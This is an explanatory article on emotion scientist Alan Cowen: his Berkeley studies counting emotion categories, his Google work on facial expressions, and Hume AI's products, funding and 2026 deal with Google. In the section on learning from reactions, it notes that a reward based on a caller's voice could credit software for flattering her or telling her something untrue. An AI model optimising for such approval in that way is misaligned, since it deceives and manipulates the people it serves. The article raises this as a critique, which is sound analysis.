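# Alan Cowen: emotion scientist and founder of Hume AI

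## The Berkeley studies: how many emotions are there?

Alan Cowen is a psychologist who studies human emotion with large surveys and machine learning. In 2021 he founded Hume AI, a company that builds voice software meant to respond to how people feel. He ran it until January 2026, when he left for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind (eWeek, *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI*, 2026). The scientific ideas behind the company date from his doctoral years at the University of California, Berkeley, where he tried to count the emotions people report and work out how they blend into one another.

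Cowen studied applied mathematics and cognitive science at Yale, where the psychologist Marvin Chun mentored him. He began his doctorate at Berkeley around 2013 and finished it in 2019. His adviser was Dacher Keltner, who studies emotions such as awe, embarrassment and compassion. Keltner co-wrote the studies that made Cowen well known and later became chief scientific adviser to Hume AI. Earlier in his career, Keltner had spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher under the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose tradition Cowen went on to challenge. Ekman is best known for the idea that a few emotions have universal facial expressions.

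### The dispute Cowen entered

Ekman's basic emotion theory holds that people everywhere share a small set of distinct emotions, each with its own expression. The usual list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The theory's best-known evidence comes from New Guinea, where Ekman told villagers short stories and asked them which of three photographed faces fitted each one. They chose the expected face 80% to 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In his dissertation, *Mapping the passions*, Cowen (2019) credits this work with launching the modern study of emotion, but complains that later researchers turned a convenient set of photographs into dogma. Ekman never said that six categories cover all human emotion, and he wrote of some 60 expressions of anger alone.

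A second school describes feelings by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated the person is) rather than by basic categories. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly activated, so the model places them close together. They differ in how the person interprets the situation. The model came from statistical analyses of how people describe their feelings, and researchers still use it. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, a brain-scanning study, located every face and phrase it showed by valence and arousal. But according to *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, even James Russell, who developed the model, acknowledged that it gives too limited an account of full-blown emotional episodes.

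Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University goes further with her theory of constructed emotion. She argues that people build an emotion on the spot from bodily feeling, the concepts they have learned and the context they are in. Siegel, Quigley and Barrett (2018) therefore describe an emotion category as a population of highly variable instances that need not share any bodily "fingerprint". Two bouts of anger, for example, may have little in common besides the purpose for which a person groups them together.

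Cowen thought most experiments were too small to decide between these views. Many used ten or fewer stimuli and let participants choose from only five or six emotion words, so they could not find any other emotions.

### The 2017 video study

Cowen and Keltner gathered 2,185 silent videos, mostly a few seconds long, from sites such as Reddit and Tumblr for *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). Mindful's *How Many Different Human Emotions Are There?* reports that the videos included births, marriage proposals, spiders, pratfalls, sexual acts, natural disasters and awkward handshakes. In all, 853 English speakers in the United States watched samples of the clips online and reported how each one made them feel.

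Viewers reported their reactions in three main formats. Some saw 30 clips each and ticked every word that applied from a list of 34, such as "amusement", "awe" and "sympathy". Others also saw 30 clips but chose terms more freely from a database of 600. A further group rated 12 clips each on 14 nine-point scales, including valence, arousal, safety and effort. The study collected 27,660 responses in the first format, or roughly 13 per clip, 19,710 in the second and 276,696 individual ratings in the third.

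Cowen and Keltner recorded the share of viewers who ticked each word, which matters more than the number of ticks they collected. Suppose ten people watch a climber dangle from a cliff, and six tick fear, five tick anxiety and four tick awe. A researcher who wanted one label per clip would choose the most-ticked word, "fear". Cowen and Keltner's profile of the clip would be 0.6 for fear, 0.5 for anxiety, 0.4 for awe and zero for the other 31 words. Suppose a clip of an infected wound scores 0.6 for fear, 0.5 for disgust and 0.5 for horror. It would also be labelled "fear", but the two profiles are about 0.95 apart, the square root of 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.5². Single labels are also less stable. If one viewer of the climber had ticked anxiety instead of fear, the label would change from "fear" to "anxiety", while the profile would move by only 0.14.

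A profile is a point in a space with 34 axes, which gives semantic space theory its name. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018), Cowen and Keltner argued that the long-running debate between categorical and dimensional accounts of emotion had conflated three questions: how many dimensions the space has, which concepts describe it best, and whether the states in it form separate clusters or blend into one another.

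The 34 words may describe fewer than 34 emotions, because viewers may treat two words as synonyms or tick a word so erratically that it carries no information. The study therefore used split-half canonical correlation analysis to count the distinct dimensions in the ratings. The analyst divides each clip's raters into two halves and averages each half, which gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per clip and one column per word. The analyst then finds the weights *a* for X and *b* for Y that maximize the correlation between X*a* and Y*b* across all the clips. That pair of weighted sums is the first dimension. The second is the most highly correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Synonyms merge into one dimension. Erratic ticking in one half of the raters cannot predict ticking in the other, so it produces no reliable correlation when the analyst checks the result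 on raters left out of the fitting. The study counts the dimensions whose correlations hold up in this check.

This test gave 24 to 26 dimensions. Cowen and Keltner ran a second analysis that matched the ticked words against the freer descriptions, and reported 27 dimensions as their main count across methods. Each of the 27 corresponds to a recognizable category, such as nostalgia, craving, awkwardness or empathic pain. For three quarters of the clips, viewers showed statistically significant agreement on at least one category. Agreement averaged 54%, compared with 27% for simulated viewers who ticked at random.

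**Categories, or valence and arousal?** The study tested how well ratings on the 34 categories and ratings on the 14 scales predicted each other. The categories largely accounted for the scale ratings, but the scales left much of the category ratings unexplained. According to Cowen's dissertation, valence and arousal together captured 29.1% of the systematic variance in reported experience, and the six basic emotions captured 30.2%.

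For the second figure, Cowen scored the six emotions using only the category that most raters chose for each clip, on the ground that basic emotion research assumes discrete categories. This is the single-label scoring from the cliff example, and it loses information however long the list of categories is. Some of the missing 70% must therefore come from the scoring rather than from having only six words. The comparison with the 14 scales doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that categories capture more than general features do.

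Many clips fell between categories. Cowen and Keltner traced gradients, for instance from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust, along which the ratings on the general scales also changed smoothly. A strict reading of basic emotion theory predicts gaps there. But the clips were not spread evenly either, and Cowen and Keltner describe the space as "neither simply clustered nor uniform". The results partly support each older school. The categories carry the information, as Ekman's followers would expect, but they have no sharp boundaries.

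### Voices, faces, music and sculpture

The videos tested what people feel. Cowen's next studies mostly tested what people recognize in others, and two of them compared cultures.

| Study | Material | Raters | Emotion words offered | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 2,185 clips | 853 US | 34 | 27 |
| Vocal bursts | 2,032 sounds | 1,105 US | 30 | 24 |
| Faces and bodies | 1,500 photographs | 1,794 US | 28 | 28 |
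| Speech prosody | 2,519 recordings | 1,969 US, 376 Indian | 30 | 12 in both cultures |
| Music | 2,168 samples | 1,591 US, 1,256 Chinese | 28 | 13 in both cultures |

Vocal bursts are wordless sounds such as laughs, sighs and gasps. For this study 56 actors imagined emotional situations and made whatever sound came to them, and listeners then judged the recordings by category, on 13 scales or in their own words. They could tell 24 emotions apart. (The dissertation gives 1,105 listeners; the published methods, in *Mapping vocal emotion*, give 1,017.)

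Prosody, the tune and rhythm of speech apart from its words, turned out to convey fewer emotions, or at least fewer that are recognized across cultures. A hundred actors from five countries spoke while imagining 19 different situations, and listeners in the United States and India rated their speech. To find the patterns both groups shared, Cowen and his co-authors devised a variant of principal components analysis that searches for ratings that agree across cultures. It found 12 dimensions, out of 14 that listeners could reliably distinguish within a culture. A later review, *The expression of awe*, notes that awe was among the 12.

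The music study followed the same plan with American and Chinese listeners. The researchers asked participants to contribute pieces that evoked particular emotions, then checked the result on a further 327 samples, which included traditional Chinese music. Thirteen of 14 dimensions held in both countries. American ratings of emotion categories predicted how pleasant Chinese listeners found a piece better than American ratings of pleasantness did. This counts against the theory that emotions are built from valence, or pleasantness, which implies that the pleasantness ratings should have been the better predictor. Cowen concluded that people first register something like triumph or sadness and only afterwards work out how pleasant it was, with their culture shaping that second step.

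A more mundane explanation is that people name feelings to each other every day but almost never score them from one to nine, so practice alone could make the words more consistent than the scales. The music data cannot rule this out. They do support the more modest and more secure conclusion that the responses of listeners in one country predict a good deal about the responses of listeners in the other.

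In 2020, Cowen and Keltner studied ancient art, partly to address the worry that films and television have taught everyone the same expressions. They used 63 sculptures from the ancient Americas that show people in identifiable situations. One group of Americans judged the faces without seeing the situations, and another group said what emotion they would expect in each situation. The judgments matched the expectations for five expressions: pain under torture, strain in heavy lifting, anger in combat, elation in social touch and sadness in defeat. The design rules out Western influence on the sculptors but not on the judges, who were all modern Westerners. The sculptors may also have carved how a defeated man ought to look rather than how one does look.

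### Does the list of words decide the answer?

Critics challenged the figure of 27 categories. Barrett and three engineers from her university (2018) welcomed the replication of earlier studies of emotion words and praised the design, in which each viewer saw only a sample of the clips. But they objected that viewers had chosen from 34 words that the researchers picked in advance. In their view, the analysis measured how well the ratings conform to a ready-made list and could not discover whether the categories exist. They recommended graded ratings instead of yes-or-no ticks, and a conventional rule that counts a component only if it explains more variance than a single word would.

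Cowen and Keltner replied that their method looks for structure without assuming in advance what it is. It does not require 27 dimensions or any other number. They also explained why they had avoided the conventional rule. If viewers agreed perfectly about which clips inspire awe, but ratings of awe were unrelated to those for any other word on the list, the awe component would explain only about one word's worth of variance. The conventional rule would discard that component, even though a test based on agreement between raters would keep it.

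The reply is right about the statistics but answers only half of the objection. The method can find fewer dimensions than there are words, but never more. Listeners to speech had 30 words available and shared only 12 dimensions, so a long list does not by itself produce a high count. With faces, though, all 28 words came out as separate dimensions, which suggests that a longer list would have given a larger number. Cowen's dissertation also describes an exercise without clips, in which 757 people judged the similarity of 600 English emotion words, yielding 49 candidate dimensions. The freer descriptions in the video study help somewhat, since they drew on a vocabulary far larger than 34 words, but they were still in English. Cowen and Keltner call 27 a minimum, and Cowen (2021), again with Keltner, gives the number only as "upwards of 25".

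Barrett's group later reanalyzed the ratings in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020). They used a method that sorts data into groups without labels and found no clear number of groups smaller than the original 34. A principal components analysis with one common stopping rule gave five components, while other rules gave more. When they grouped 908 of the clips by the 14 general scales alone, they got three clusters, each a mixture of several emotions.

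The failure to find clean groups barely weakens Cowen's position, because he had already said that emotions blend into one another. The five components are a bigger problem for him, because they show that the count depends on what an analyst treats as a dimension. Someone who wants the few broad patterns that explain most of the variation will stop at about five, while one who wants every distinction that viewers make reliably will go past 20. The choice may be a matter of taste for a psychologist, but it matters more to an engineer who wants software to tell awkwardness from anxiety, since only the longer list includes that distinction.

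Barrett also objected to averaging, and Cowen and Keltner's reply did not answer this. Each profile pools responses from about a dozen people. If five of ten viewers tick fear and five tick disgust, the average shows an even blend, whether the same five people ticked both or two separate groups ticked one each. People also differ in how finely they divide up their feelings, so a space that fits the group may fit few of its members. Barrett's point that one person's anger can come with an urge to attack and another's with a sense of defeat concerns what happens in bodies and situations, and self-reports cannot settle it. The surveys also could not show whether people outside a laboratory make these expressions when the occasion calls for them. Cowen investigated that question using millions of online videos in a deep learning study that *Nature* published in 2021.

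## The deep learning studies: from Google to Hume AI

Cowen worked on the *Nature* study at Google, where he was employed during his doctorate and for about a year after it. There and later at Hume AI, he used deep neural networks, which learn a task from labelled examples, to annotate far more faces and voices than people could rate by hand. These networks also reproduce the habits of the people who labelled the examples, and Cowen tries to remove those habits in much of his later research.

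### What Cowen did at Google

The Org's *Alan Cowen*, an unsourced profile on an org-chart site, lists a job at Google from December 2015 to March 2021 and an advisory role at Facebook from May 2016 to August 2018. Dial also mentions five years at Google in *Minter Dialogue with Dr Alan Cowen*. In *Hume AI with Alan Cowen*, a 2022 interview on the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, Cowen said he had worked with both companies during graduate school. According to *The Story of Hume AI*, he had planned to become a professor but stayed longer at Google when the pandemic cancelled academic job searches.

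His rank is less clear. Aegis Ventures' biography, *Dr. Alan Cowen, PhD*, says he "led the Affective Computing team at Google". Affective computing is research on software that detects or responds to emotion. Scale AI, a data company, says only that he "helped establish" that research, and Google calls him a visiting researcher on its blog. The more modest description is safer, since Aegis has a stake in his company. His publications are firmer evidence. He is listed under Google Research on a 2020 paper about emotion in text, and four Google employees co-wrote the *Nature* study with him and Keltner: Florian Schroff, Brendan Jou, Hartwig Adam and Gautam Prasad.

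### Six million videos

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, asked whether people around the world make the same faces on the same occasions. To train a neural network to label facial expressions, they had English-speaking raters in India make 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, explain that the raters chose from 28 labels without training or definitions, because the aim was to capture how an average person would read the face. The network follows a face through a clip, extracts features from each frame and passes them in order to a component that retains information from earlier frames, since a face that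 looks angry for an instant may turn out a moment later to be confused or awed.

The researchers kept the 16 labels on which the network did best: amusement, anger, awe, concentration, confusion, contempt, contentment, desire, disappointment, doubt, elation, interest, pain, sadness, surprise and triumph. The network performed consistently across demographic groups on an existing set of photographs. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, still worried about bias because the check sorted people into only four racial categories.

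A second network used each video's images, title and description to assign it to one or more of 653 contexts, such as weddings, fireworks and weight lifting. The team ran both networks on three million public videos shot on mobile phones, because they thought such videos were more likely to show natural expressions. But the images used by the context network also included faces. If it used grins to identify practical jokes, the results would link grins with jokes even if people didn't really grin more during them. The team therefore repeated the experiment on three million other videos, with a context network that used only titles and descriptions and distinguished 1,953 contexts. The associations were similar, though slightly less consistent.

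For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each expression went with each context. With 16 expressions and 653 contexts, that makes 10,448 correlations per region. They then correlated one region's set with another's. An invented example with only four correlations per region shows how this works:

| Expression and context | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
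| Awe at fireworks | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Awe at practical jokes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Amusement at fireworks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Amusement at practical jokes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Regions A and B have the same pattern, so the correlation between their columns is 1, even though every association in B is half as strong as in A. In region C, people look just as amused by fireworks as by practical jokes, and the correlation with A is 0.71.

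Cowen and Prasad report that, in the real data, 70% of the associations found in each region were shared across the world. Anwar made a looser claim in a Berkeley press release, writing that people from different cultures share about 70% of the facial expressions they use in response to situations. The 70% describes how similar the patterns are, and the patterns could match even if people watching fireworks looked awed only occasionally in every region.

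Each of the 16 expressions had distinct associations that held around the world. Neighboring regions were generally more alike than distant ones. Africa, for instance, resembled the Middle East more than it did India. Cowen told Scientific American that a region was often closer to the worldwide average than to any of its direct neighbors.

### Barrett's objections

Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study for *Nature*, called its use of video and context "absolutely a step forward". Her main complaint was that the raters all came from one country and chose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of physical descriptions such as "scowl". A network trained on their answers would reproduce their beliefs about faces, however sophisticated the modelling. According to Nature Asia's summary of the commentary, she wanted future networks to learn from more diverse cultural groups.

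Part of the finding survives this objection. If the label "triumph" is wrong, the expression could be called "pattern 16" and would still turn up at sporting events across regions. The objection is more serious if the raters relied on something other than the face. Cowen told the podcast that people in sunglasses strike raters as proud, and that someone in sports clothes is easy to read as triumphant or disappointed. A network that learns to associate a helmet with triumph will find triumph at sporting events everywhere. The experiment with titles and descriptions only stops faces from influencing the context labels, so context can still influence the labels for faces.

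Cowen answered that the team had discarded the predictions most affected by such biases. This left 16 expressions, which he estimated in 2022 captured only about half of the information people get from a face.

Jeffrey Cohn, a University of Pittsburgh psychologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, raised a different limitation. He said that even a perfect association between a face and an occasion is a long way from showing what the face means, because expressions and emotions do not match one to one. Cowen agreed that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He added that the same expression at a sporting event might accompany a more pleasant experience in one culture than in another. Barrett's group published evidence against a simple match later in 2021. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying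 emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) found that even actors do not use one standard face for each emotion.

Researchers still disagree about how universal expressions are. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a paper on designing artificial social characters, cites evidence that people in East Asian cultures often recognize fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than Westerners do. A broad smile that suggests competence in the West may suggest naivety in the East. These results are compatible with Cowen's because they concern how people interpret expressions, whereas he measured when people make them. For example, people in Tokyo and Chicago could both smile at weddings but judge a smiling stranger differently.

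### GoEmotions

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), which Cowen co-wrote with colleagues at Google, applied a long list of emotions to written language. Raters labeled 58,009 English Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. The Berkeley video study also had 27 emotions, but the researchers drew up the *GoEmotions* list for text, so it includes approval, gratitude and curiosity and leaves out awe and nostalgia.

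The 82 raters were again English speakers in India. Demszky and colleagues cited the agreement between Indian and American listeners in Cowen's prosody study, but slang and sarcasm on Reddit may be harder to judge from another country than a tone of voice. Three raters read each comment, and two more read it when the first three had no label in common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, and at least three agreed for 31%.

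The team then trained BERT, a standard language model at the time, to predict the labels. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it catches). Gratitude is easy to spot because people usually express it with "thanks", and the model scored 0.86 on it, with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.95. Grief, the rarest emotion in the set, scored zero. The average was 0.46, but the model did better with broader categories. It averaged 0.64 when the researchers merged the emotions into Ekman's six and 0.69 when they asked only whether a comment was positive, negative, ambiguous or neutral.

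In 2022 Cowen called GoEmotions probably the best resource of its kind for language. Researchers now treat it more as a useful reference point with known faults. *Emo Pillars* (2025) criticizes the low agreement between raters and the very uneven frequencies of the emotions, but still finds the dataset "very valuable" for a first evaluation. The paper's own model scored 0.55 after training on the dataset. Newer models may not be able to score much higher, because the raters saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, and more labels seem to fit a remark out of context. *EmoS* (2026), a test of how well AI follows emotion in video and speech, still uses the GoEmotions categories.

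### Learning from imitations

At Hume AI, Cowen tried to deal with rater bias by asking participants to imitate expressions as well as judge them. His main collaborators were Jeffrey Brooks, Panagiotis Tzirakis and Alice Baird, along with Keltner and the psychologist Xia Fang of Zhejiang University.

Suppose one of the original photographs shows a man in sunglasses with a slight smile, and viewers rate him as proud, partly because of the sunglasses. A network trained on that photograph could learn to associate sunglasses with pride. The researchers instead ask 15 randomly chosen people in each country to photograph themselves copying his smile, and train the network to predict the original's average rating from those photographs alone. The imitators' age, sex, clothing and lighting vary, and few of them wear sunglasses. Because the researchers assigned the pictures at random, an imitator's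 appearance gives no clue to the rating, and only the movement of the face is useful for predicting it. The researchers then test the network on the original photographs, which were not used in training, to see which of the viewers' judgments it can predict.

They also avoided translating emotion words. The network made a separate set of predictions for each country, and the researchers gave it no information linking the Chinese word for joy to the English one. If people in two countries used "joy" for opposite expressions, the results would show it.

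The team used this method for vocal bursts (Brooks, 2023, *Hume AI Publication in Nature Human Behavior*) and then for faces (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*).

| | Vocal bursts | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2,756 recordings | 4,659 images |
| People who imitated them | 4,031 | 5,833 |
| Imitations | 282,906 | 423,193 |
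| Countries | China, India, South Africa, United States, Venezuela | The same five and Ethiopia |
| Emotion words offered | 48 | 48 |
| Kinds of expression found | 24 | 28 |
| Kinds shared by all the countries | 21 | 21 |

(Brooks's company post counts 8,941 people in the first group of the vocal study; the paper's abstract gives the 4,031 shown here.)

The meanings of the vocal bursts were 79% preserved across the five countries. Three of the 24 kinds had the same main meaning in only four countries. Twelve facial expressions, including anger, boredom, pain and triumph, matched direct translations of the same word in all six countries. Others matched closely, such as one that meant "contemplation" in some places and "doubt" in others. Participants had 48 words available, so the length of the list did not determine the number of expressions found, though it may have done so in the Berkeley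 study of faces.

The face study also gives a rough idea of how much appearance and background had affected people's ratings. Brooks and colleagues found 31 kinds of emotion that all six countries shared when they analyzed people's ratings of the original photographs. When the network had to rely on facial movement, strong evidence remained for 21. Some of the difference may come from the network missing subtle movements that people notice, but Barrett's worry about what raters respond to looks justified.

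Random assignment breaks the link between the imitator's looks and the rating, but not links between expressions and other details in the original pictures. If most of the people shouting in them were athletes, viewers might call the shout triumphant because of the sports clothes, and the network would learn to connect triumph with shouting. The researchers partly addressed this by having 7,957 other people rate the imitations without seeing the originals. The samples were also uneven, with 2,576 imitators from the United States in the face study and 149 from Ethiopia, only 26 of them women.

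### From the face to the feeling

The imitation studies measured what expressions convey to other people. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) addressed Cohn's harder question of how faces relate to feelings. They worked with the four Google researchers from the *Nature* study and reused the Berkeley video clips. This time viewers filmed themselves on webcams as they watched and then reported what they felt, producing 45,231 recordings, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan.

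A statistical model using one American viewer's facial expressions could only weakly predict how a clip made other Americans feel on average, with a correlation of 0.26. In Japan the correlation was 0.14. When the researchers used the average expression of many viewers instead, the estimated correlations rose to 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. People react to the same clip so differently that one American recording captured just 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average reaction, which alone limits the correlation to 0.38, the square root of 0.145.

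Japanese viewers generally showed less intense expressions, especially of joy and disgust. A model trained in one country did poorly in the other but improved dramatically once the researchers adjusted for intensity. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, though each watched 274 clips on average.

The results for individuals were weak even though the instructions told viewers to use their faces expressively. The researchers had added that instruction after people in a pilot said they had been holding back. The strong results depend on having many people react to the same thing, which a film studio can arrange when testing a trailer, but a conversational product has one user, who may well be holding back.

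## Hume AI: founding, funding and departure

Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, dates Hume AI's founding to March 2021, the month Cowen's job at Google ended. For its first three years, the company worked on software that measures expression. It moved into conversational software in 2024.

The extra time he spent at Google during the pandemic had frustrated him. "It's tough at a company like Google to really ship things out," he says in *The Story of Hume AI*, and he thought he could do more from outside to make the technology available to others. He also worried that an AI system pursuing a narrow goal, with no grasp of how people feel, could exploit them without anyone intending it. He told Axios, in *Startup teaches AI to read emotions*, that AI should aim to make people happier, not to make them buy or click.

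Hume AI is named after the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739 that emotions drive choice. The company concludes that emotions should therefore guide any algorithm meant to serve people's preferences. That conclusion goes further than Hume's argument, which described what moves people to act. Hume also famously warned that how things are does not settle how they ought to be.

### The early team and the money

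Sources disagree on whether Cowen founded the company alone. Aegis Ventures, its first backer, calls him the founder, while Hume AI (2026) called him a co-founder in the press release that announced his departure. Contrary Research names only Cowen as founder but includes two people from Aegis in the founding team. John Beadle, a co-founder of Aegis, was founding investor, chief financial officer and a board member. Janet Ho, a former managing partner at Aegis who had worked at the games company Zynga and the online retailer Rakuten, became chief operating officer. The titles "founder" and "co-founder" may reflect different views of whether an investor who also runs the finances counts as a founder.

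Aegis invested the first $5 million. In January 2023 Hume AI announced that it had raised $12.7 million in a Series A round, usually a startup's first large funding round. Union Square Ventures led the round, and Axios lists Northwell Holdings, Comcast Ventures, LG Technology Ventures, Wisdom Ventures and the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp among the other investors. The company then had 13 employees and a private test version that, according to Cowen, a few hundred companies were using for call-center analytics, health technology and AI research. It also had research partnerships with laboratories at Mount Sinai, Boston University Medical Center and Harvard Medical School. Hume AI said the laboratories were examining whether its tools could help screen patients, diagnose mental illness and predict crises.

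Union Square Ventures, the lead investor, wrote in *Hume AI* (2023) that such software could reinforce unhealthy temptations when people are most vulnerable to them, make deepfakes more convincing or entrench stereotypes.

Hume AI raised $50 million in a Series B round led by EQT Ventures in March 2024. Union Square, Northwell, Comcast and LG invested again, while Metaplanet and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross invested for the first time. The company had grown from 15 employees to 30 in the previous year, according to Hume AI's *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* (2024).

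These three sums add up to $67.7 million. eWeek gave the total as $74 million in January 2026, the same figure as WIRED, and the investment database PitchBook put it at close to $80 million. Startups often take smaller investments between rounds without announcing them, which could account for the difference of $6 million to $12 million, but none of these sources has published a breakdown.

### Measuring expression

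The first product was the Expression Measurement API, an online service for other companies' software. A developer sends in a recording, picture or transcript and gets back scores. Contrary Research counts 48 dimensions for the face, 48 for the voice and 53 for text. The service offers the Berkeley profiles commercially, at up to eight cents a minute.

A call center, however, usually wants to know which customers are about to cancel, not how much awe they express. Hume AI therefore added Custom Models, which use transfer learning. A business supplies examples labelled with the outcome it cares about, and a small model learns to predict that outcome from the expression scores. Because the scores already summarize each recording, the small model needs far fewer examples than one that starts from raw sound. This approach also avoids the hardest question in Cowen's research, because a call center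 can use a certain flatness of voice to predict cancellations without knowing what the customer feels.

### An exchange with EVI

In March 2024, Hume AI launched the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), which holds spoken conversations. If a caller said, "I've been on hold for twenty minutes," the first version of EVI would have handled the sentence roughly as follows.

1. The caller's device streams sound to Hume AI's servers over a connection that stays open in both directions, so that the software can start work before the sentence is over.
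2. A speech recognizer converts the sound into text. Alongside it, a prosody model scores the caller's tone of voice, and the software attaches those scores to the sentence. In an illustration for its current measurement product, Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, this very sentence gets 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest.
3. The software judges from the tone of voice whether the caller has finished. Silence alone is a poor guide, since people pause in the middle of sentences. In *Introducing Hume’s Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* the company describes this step as the real bottleneck in replying quickly without interrupting.
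4. A language model receives the words together with the scores and writes a reply. Hume AI supplies its own model and lets developers add one from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.
5. A speech generator reads the reply aloud in a tone that suits the caller's words and manner. If the caller breaks in, the voice stops and the software listens again.

The scores matter most in the fourth step. A language model given only the transcript has to infer from the words whether the caller is furious or joking. With the scores, it can produce an apology for one caller and a playful reply for the other. But it can only use what the prosody model measures, so a quaver in the voice that has no score is lost when the speech is converted to text.

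EVI 2, released later in 2024, removed that step. Cowen told VentureBeat, in *Who needs GPT-4o voice mode?*, that it "just takes in audio signals and outputs audio signals", as OpenAI's voice mode did. Such a model cuts the sound into tokens, small units like the word fragments that language models process, and predicts the tokens of a spoken reply. It can do this without a transcript or a list of named emotions. This makes it harder for developers to see what the model detected in a voice, whereas in the first version they could read the scores.

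### Learning from reactions

Hume AI also wanted EVI to learn from how people respond to it. Developers usually refine chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Cowen said in the 2024 announcement that such ratings are superficial and error-prone. He wanted AI to learn "directly from proxies of human happiness", meaning signs of satisfaction in the user's voice and behavior. The company calls its method reinforcement learning from human expression.

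Suppose EVI answers the caller on hold in one of two ways. After an apology and a promise to put her through, her frustration score falls from 0.68 to 0.30. After a cheerful list of this week's offers, it rises to 0.75. If the reward is the drop in frustration, the apology gets a reward of 0.38 and the list of offers −0.07, and training shifts the model toward apologies without anyone having to fill in a form. Contrary Research describes the method more narrowly, as tuning a model's output toward the qualities people prefer in a voice. That could mean only learning which voices listeners like, which is easier than learning what makes them happy and very different from it.

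The webcam study from Cowen's own group suggests that the signal is noisy, since faces predicted feelings well only after the researchers averaged many viewers of the same clip. Hume AI says it trained EVI on data from millions of human interactions, so it has plenty of data to average. But two conversations are seldom the same, and the software must decide which replies are similar enough to pool. More data would not solve a second problem. A caller may sound happier because the software flattered her or told her something untrue, and a reward based on her voice would count that as success. Cowen implicitly acknowledges this limitation by using the word "proxies".

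### Octave and the voice business

The third main product, Octave, turns text into speech. Hume AI presented the first model in December 2024. Product Hunt's *Hume AI* page lists the launch of the text-to-speech product in February 2025 and of Octave 2 in October 2025. Older systems learn how to pronounce a sentence, while Octave is a speech-language model, trained on language and speech together, so it can infer from a script that it should whisper a secret or shout about a victory. Users can describe a voice in words, copy one from a short sample or add stage directions. Hume AI said that Octave 2 was 40% faster than the first version, cost half as much and covered 11 languages.

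By this point Hume AI had largely moved from analysing vocal expression for other people's software to selling voices, in competition with OpenAI, Google and the speech company ElevenLabs. EVI 3, released in May 2025, could speak in any of more than 100,000 voices that users had created. The company reported a response time under 300 milliseconds, but in practice callers would notice a delay of 1.2 seconds between the end of their speech and the reply. Hume AI said this delay was shorter than those of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Live. It also reported that Octave did well against ElevenLabs in internal tests.

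Contrary Research reports that Hume AI had 3,500 sign-ups by early 2025, growing by about 200 a week, and more than 100,000 developers and businesses by November 2025. At 200 a week, that increase would have taken about nine years. The 3,500 figure probably predates early 2025, because *The Story of Hume AI* gives the same numbers and mentions only the company's measurement tools. The 100,000 figure may include everyone who opened a free account. Contrary Research also reports that Vonova, which builds customer-service agents, had 40% lower operating costs, and that hpy, which makes software for therapists, found that patients followed through on 70% more of their tasks. Neither result comes with a description of the comparison behind it, so they are better evidence of who used the products than of how well the products worked.

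### The agreement with Google

On January 22, 2026, Hume AI announced that Cowen had joined Google, that Google had licensed some of Hume's technology and that Andrew Ettinger was the new chief executive. Ettinger had been chief revenue officer of Appen, which supplies AI laboratories with training data. The companies did not disclose the price. About seven engineers went with Cowen to Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals*, they were to improve the voice abilities of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Cowen, who had earlier left Google because he found it hard to get his work out to the public from there, returned to work on one of the most widely used AI products in the world.

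Hume AI remains independent, and because the license is non-exclusive, it can keep using the technology and license it to Google's competitors. The Decoder nonetheless called the arrangement "a covert takeover with extra steps". Such deals interest competition authorities, which can examine large acquisitions, often before they close. A big company that hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology can get much of what it would have bought, while the startup continues to exist and there may be no merger to report. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's team, together with a license, counted as a merger, but cleared it.

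Google has used the same structure for larger teams. In 2024 it licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and hired both co-founders and 30 of its roughly 130 employees. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round, and that Character.AI would stop developing its own models. Shareholders were thus paid much as they would have been in a sale. According to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026), Google DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to pay about $100 million to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including the chief executive.

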